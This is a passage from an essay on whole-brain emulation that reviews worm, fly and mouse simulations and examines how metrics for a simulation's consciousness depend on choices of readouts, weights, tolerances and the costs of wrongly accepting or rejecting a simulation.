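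BAAIWorm contains no neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on neurons without passing through a synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them, although the worm has genes for more than 300. The omission matters to function because some signals between neurons do not travel through synapses. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms with light, recorded responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted for this reason. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an integrated worm simulation of this type as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete copy of the nervous system.

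Recent fly simulations cover far more neurons in much less detail. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) uses a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain with 139,248 neurons. Each neuron has a single voltage that decays toward a resting value of −52 mV. When the voltage reaches −45 mV, the program records a spike and resets the voltage to −52 mV, so the model never reproduces the large voltage pulse of a real spike. The neuron equations also omit ion concentrations, separate voltages for the dendrites and the electric field between cells.

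To check the new model, the author tried to reproduce the results of an earlier fly model by Shiu and colleagues. Some matched fully, three matched partly and two failed. One failure probably arose because the new model drops every connection with fewer than five synapses, which weakens its response to a faint taste of sugar. The other has no known explanation. Agreement with an earlier model is only indirect evidence that the new model matches a real fly.

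Other researchers have used similar equations with different readouts. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the model to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, without adjusting any of Shiu and colleagues' parameters. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) examines how neurons in the visual system respond to patterns at different angles. A good result on one readout would be little evidence of a good result on the other, and neither readout involves any variable outside the neurons.

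The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that in 2025 researchers simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, neuron by neuron, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They included detail within each cell, which the fly models lack, but simulated the cortex at rest, with no task to score. Adding detail to a simulation does not automatically make it more accurate, because somebody has to measure or guess the values of each added variable.

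Zanichelli and colleagues rate simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. These include the accuracy of connections, the variety of cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation, but not electric fields or metabolism, and the assessment leaves out consciousness. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) summarises the ratings of 12 leading simulations as strong on connectivity but weak on checks against behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call for standard criteria that include both predictions of activity and responses to controlled disturbances.

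### Six choices

Anyone who builds a metric for consciousness has to choose its readouts, interventions, time window, units, weights and tolerance. Each choice can reverse a verdict, so she should make them all before she sees any scores. Otherwise she could set the tolerance just high enough to pass a simulation she liked.

The readouts have to suit the animal and the recording method. Spike times are a natural choice for a mouse, but only a few of a worm's neurons are thought to spike. Calcium imaging usually takes between 1 and 30 images a second, so it can't show whether a simulation is accurate to the millisecond. If nobody can record a variable in the living brain, the researcher should list its score as unknown, because leaving it out of the metric has the same effect as giving it an error of zero.

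Some interventions make no sense. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a gas, whose temperature, pressure and volume depend on one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding the other two constant. Changing a brain's electric field while leaving all currents as they are raises a similar problem. The currents produce the field, so the experimenter would need an outside source and would have to say whether its contribution counts as part of the brain's field. An intervention also needs a counterpart in the simulation. Blocking a neuropeptide in a worm has no counterpart in a program that doesn't include neuropeptides.

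A metric's time window determines which failures it can detect. Neuropeptides in the worm act over seconds to hours, so a simulation without them might do well in a one-second test. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program by Simeon and colleagues that predicts a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. That program would look reliable over five seconds but not over two minutes.

How large an error looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a simulation's potassium concentration is wrong by 0.2 millimoles per litre. That is about 5% of the concentration in a waking mouse's cortex, but half the difference between sleeping and waking. The simulation therefore seems accurate if the metric divides each error by the variable's average value, but poor if it divides by the difference between sleeping and waking.

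### Why one total misleads

Suppose a researcher scores two new simulations, A and B, on their spikes and the electric field between cells. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 is as bad as omitting the variable.

| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Spike error | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Field error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total with weights of 0.9 for spikes and 0.1 for the field | 0.068 | 0.10 |
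| Total with equal weights | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Worst score | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A is closer to the brain when spikes get a weight of 0.9 and fields get 0.1, but B is closer when the weights are equal. A is closer whenever spikes get more than five sixths of the weight, and no measurement of spikes or fields can show whether they should. Choosing the weights requires a view about what experience depends on, which is the question the researcher couldn't answer.

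A simulation can also get a low total while leaving out a variable entirely. With weights of 0.9 for the spikes and 0.1 for the field, a third simulation with perfect spikes and no field would score 0.10, the same as B. In general, a total of *S* guarantees only that the error in a variable with weight *w* is at most *S* ÷ *w*. For the field in this example, that limit is 1, which is the error of a simulation with no field.

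Equal weights are not neutral either. Suppose the researcher adds eight readouts of membrane voltage, with about the same error as the spikes, and weights all ten readouts equally. The field's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and A is ahead again, although she added the voltages only because they were easy to record and never decided that the field mattered less.

### Separate scores, the worst score and separate theories

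The simplest alternative is to report each score without combining them. One simulation is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every variable and better on at least one. Neither A nor B meets this condition, so the researcher can't rank them, which accurately reflects what she knows. But she may still have to choose between them, and with dozens of variables hardly any two simulations would be comparable.

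The worst score gives her a ranking and a stronger guarantee. If B's worst score is 0.10, none of its listed variables has an error above 0.10, so she doesn't need to know which of them matter to experience. But the guarantee doesn't cover variables missing from the list, and one irrelevant variable can decide the ranking. If the field turns out to be irrelevant to experience, she will have rejected the simulation with the more accurate spikes. She also still has to choose units that put the errors on a common scale.

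A third approach is to give a separate verdict for each theory. For example, a simulation might pass under a spike-based theory if its spike error is at most 0.05, and under a field-based theory if its field error is at most 0.20.

| What experience depends on | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes only | Close enough | Not close enough |
| The field only | Not close enough | Close enough |
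| Both | Not close enough | Not close enough |

If a theory requires a real electric field and not just numbers that describe one, both simulations fail by that theory's standard, however small their errors.

This table separates two possible meanings of a 0.9 weight on spikes. It could mean that experience depends on both variables, but nine times as strongly on spikes as on the field. Or it could mean that the researcher is 90% confident that only spikes matter and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that only the field does. In the first case, A certainly has a small error, given by its total of 0.068. In the second, A is very probably excellent, but there is a one in ten chance that it gets the only relevant variable badly wrong. Many people would feel differently about these two risks, even though the total is the same.

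Kanai and Ma treat theories such as the global workspace theory as hypotheses about which interventions and readouts to try. A theory gains support if its predicted effects appear in many subjects and tasks, and it is wrong or incomplete if they fail to appear. This is a sensible way to shorten the list of readouts, but such tests could show only that a theory has the causes right.

### Adding variables until the verdict stops changing

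One could also use a series of metrics, each with one more variable than the last, and stop when further variables make no difference. Engineers do something similar when they halve the time step of a simulation until the result stops changing. The levels in the 2008 roadmap provide an order for adding variables, since from level 4 onwards each level keeps the variables of the previous one.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the researcher uses the worst score. Simulation A scores 0.02 on spikes, 0.03 once she adds voltages, and still 0.03 after she adds potassium. It has passed three times in a row, so she might stop. If she had also added the field, the score would have jumped to 0.50.

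Halving a time step usually reduces the error predictably, but the error in one variable may not predict the error in the next, so comparing added variables to smaller time steps is misleading. If a metric uses the worst score among its variables, adding variables can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so every pass is provisional. A failure lasts through the whole series of metrics, even if the variable that caused it doesn't matter.

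A series like this still shows where the verdict changes: A's defenders and critics disagree about the field, not voltages or potassium. But a researcher may stop adding variables only if she has an independent reason to think the remaining ones add nothing, such as good evidence of scale separation.

These methods work best together. The researcher can report every score, give a verdict for each theory that has serious support, and add the worst score for readers who want one cautious number. A weighted total is acceptable only if she publishes the weights and shows how far they could change before the ranking reversed.

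### What sensitivity analysis can find

Sensitivity analysis means changing one part of a model by a known amount and measuring how much the results change. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that a taste of sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, and showed that the model still worked when they changed the strength by 30%. This is a large change, because the number of synapses that must act together to make a neuron fire goes from about 160 to about 125 if each synapse is 30% stronger, or to about 230 if each is 30% weaker. The exact strength is therefore probably not important for the behaviour they studied.

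The same method can test a variable by removing it. In BAAIWorm, removing the neurons' fibres or the connections between neurons disrupted activity throughout the network and made the simulated worm worse at moving forward. Linssen and Koene suggest running otherwise identical models with different time steps or numbers of bits, which is easier than any experiment on an animal. Researchers can use the results to decide which variables to measure more carefully and how much error to allow in each.

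Changing one variable at a time may miss combined effects. A neuron in the fly model needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. Suppose its input provides 7.5 mV. If the synapses are 5% weaker, the input is 7.125 mV and the neuron still fires. If instead the threshold is 0.3 mV higher, the neuron needs 7.3 mV and still fires. With both changes, the neuron doesn't fire because it gets 7.125 mV and needs 7.3 mV. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so researchers can test only a sample.

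A variable that is missing from a model can't appear in its results. Researchers discovered that neuropeptides matter through experiments on living worms, and they couldn't have discovered it by varying the parameters of a worm simulation that had no neuropeptides.

Even a perfect sensitivity analysis would miss a variable that matters only to experience. A field that affects nothing else, like the one in the earlier membrane example, has a sensitivity of zero whether it is irrelevant to experience or all of it. The researcher could make the field itself a readout, but this would only show that the field had changed, not whether the change matters to experience.

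Low sensitivity justifies leaving out a variable if experience depends only on function at the level of detail the test measures. It gives someone who rejects that assumption no reason to leave the variable out. High sensitivity is more widely useful, because a simulation has to reproduce the effects of any variable that strongly affects the spikes, even if only spikes matter.

### Does including everything require a duplicate?

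Including every variable seems the cautious policy if leaving one out is risky, but a critic can object that the list has no natural end. It would start with spikes and fields and continue through proteins and single molecules to quantum states, until only a physical duplicate of the brain could pass. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that an exact material copy of a brain would satisfy nearly all of their criteria, as "a somewhat inflexible and very particular kind of emulating computer." A metric that only such a copy could pass would reject every digital simulation, whether or not it was conscious, so we couldn't use it to tell which simulations were conscious.

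A metric can include a variable without requiring the simulation to duplicate it, since a number that plays the right role can count as a match. But no simulation could satisfy a metric that included the position of every molecule in a brain, because no program could calculate them all. If the tolerances were small enough, even a biological copy would fail, and so would the same brain a minute later. Kanai and Ma therefore accept that the comparison should ignore differences below the relevant grain.

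Researchers can use natural variation to set tolerances without knowing that grain. If a variable differs greatly between moments or individuals that seem alike in the relevant respect, it can have a wide tolerance. Potassium in a mouse's cortex rises more when the mouse starts to walk than when it wakes up, so being awake can't require keeping potassium within 0.1 millimoles per litre of a fixed value. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms, so a metric for what worms have in common should not require one particular worm's connections. Single molecules move constantly, so almost any molecular arrangement typical of a living brain would be within tolerance.

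This method has two limits. Variables may compensate for one another, as in the crab and lobster circuits, so the researcher should check which combinations of values usually occur as well as the range of each variable. Natural variation also can't justify omitting a feature that all conscious brains share, such as metabolism, because variation among brains gives no information about what happens without it.

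A variable should be on the list only if someone can say which theory makes it relevant, how it would contribute to experience, and at what grain. The brain's electromagnetic field qualifies, as do dendritic voltages and the regulation of the body. "Everything in the brain" does not, because there is no specific theory behind it for a researcher to examine. The drawback is that this condition may exclude a variable that matters for reasons nobody has thought of yet, but nothing could ever satisfy a metric that required complete certainty.

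### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can accept a simulation that has no experience or reject one that has it. Adding variables to the metric or tightening its tolerances makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. Which mistake is worse depends on how people will use the verdict.

Suppose first that people are deciding whether to avoid causing a simulated person apparent pain. If the simulation has no experience, avoiding this wastes some money and effort. If it does have experience and people ignore that, they may torture someone, possibly in thousands of copies, since a program is easy to copy.

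The costs are different when a healthy person is considering having her brain scanned so that a simulation can replace her. Current methods of mapping a brain's connections require dead tissue, which they destroy. If the simulation has no experience, she has died and nobody has taken her place. If people wrongly reject a simulation that would have been conscious, she continues her ordinary life. For a patient with a few days to live, wrongful rejection costs much more, so it might be reasonable for him to accept a simulation that she should refuse. (Both would also have to ask whether the conscious simulation would be the same person.)

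A simple rule expresses this. If *p* is the probability that the simulation is conscious, accepting it has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting).

If wrongly rejecting a simulation is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting it, as it might be in the case of pain, the threshold is 0.1. If the reverse is true, as it might be for the healthy person, the threshold is 0.9. A simulation with a *p* of 0.5 should then get protection from pain, but the healthy person shouldn't give up her life for it. No metric supplies *p*, which depends on how likely each theory is to be true, so the rule is better at showing which way to lean than at settling a case.

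The direction is enough to choose between ways of combining the verdicts. A simulation could qualify for protection from pain if it is close enough on one well-supported theory. Simulations A and B would both qualify, A because of its spikes and B because of its field. For a destructive scan, a simulation should pass on every well-supported theory, so neither would qualify. Even failing on every theory would not prove that a simulation has no experience, because these scores measure its distance from a particular brain. An octopus would also be far from a human brain on most of them, and many people believe octopuses are conscious.

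A yes-or-no verdict also cannot describe a simulation that is conscious but badly distorted. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders that do not occur in nature. It would be a mistake to accept such a simulation as a faithful copy, or to reject it as unconscious and remove its protections. The researcher therefore needs to tolerate large deviations from the original when deciding whether a simulation deserves protection, but only much smaller ones when deciding whether its experience is like the original person's.
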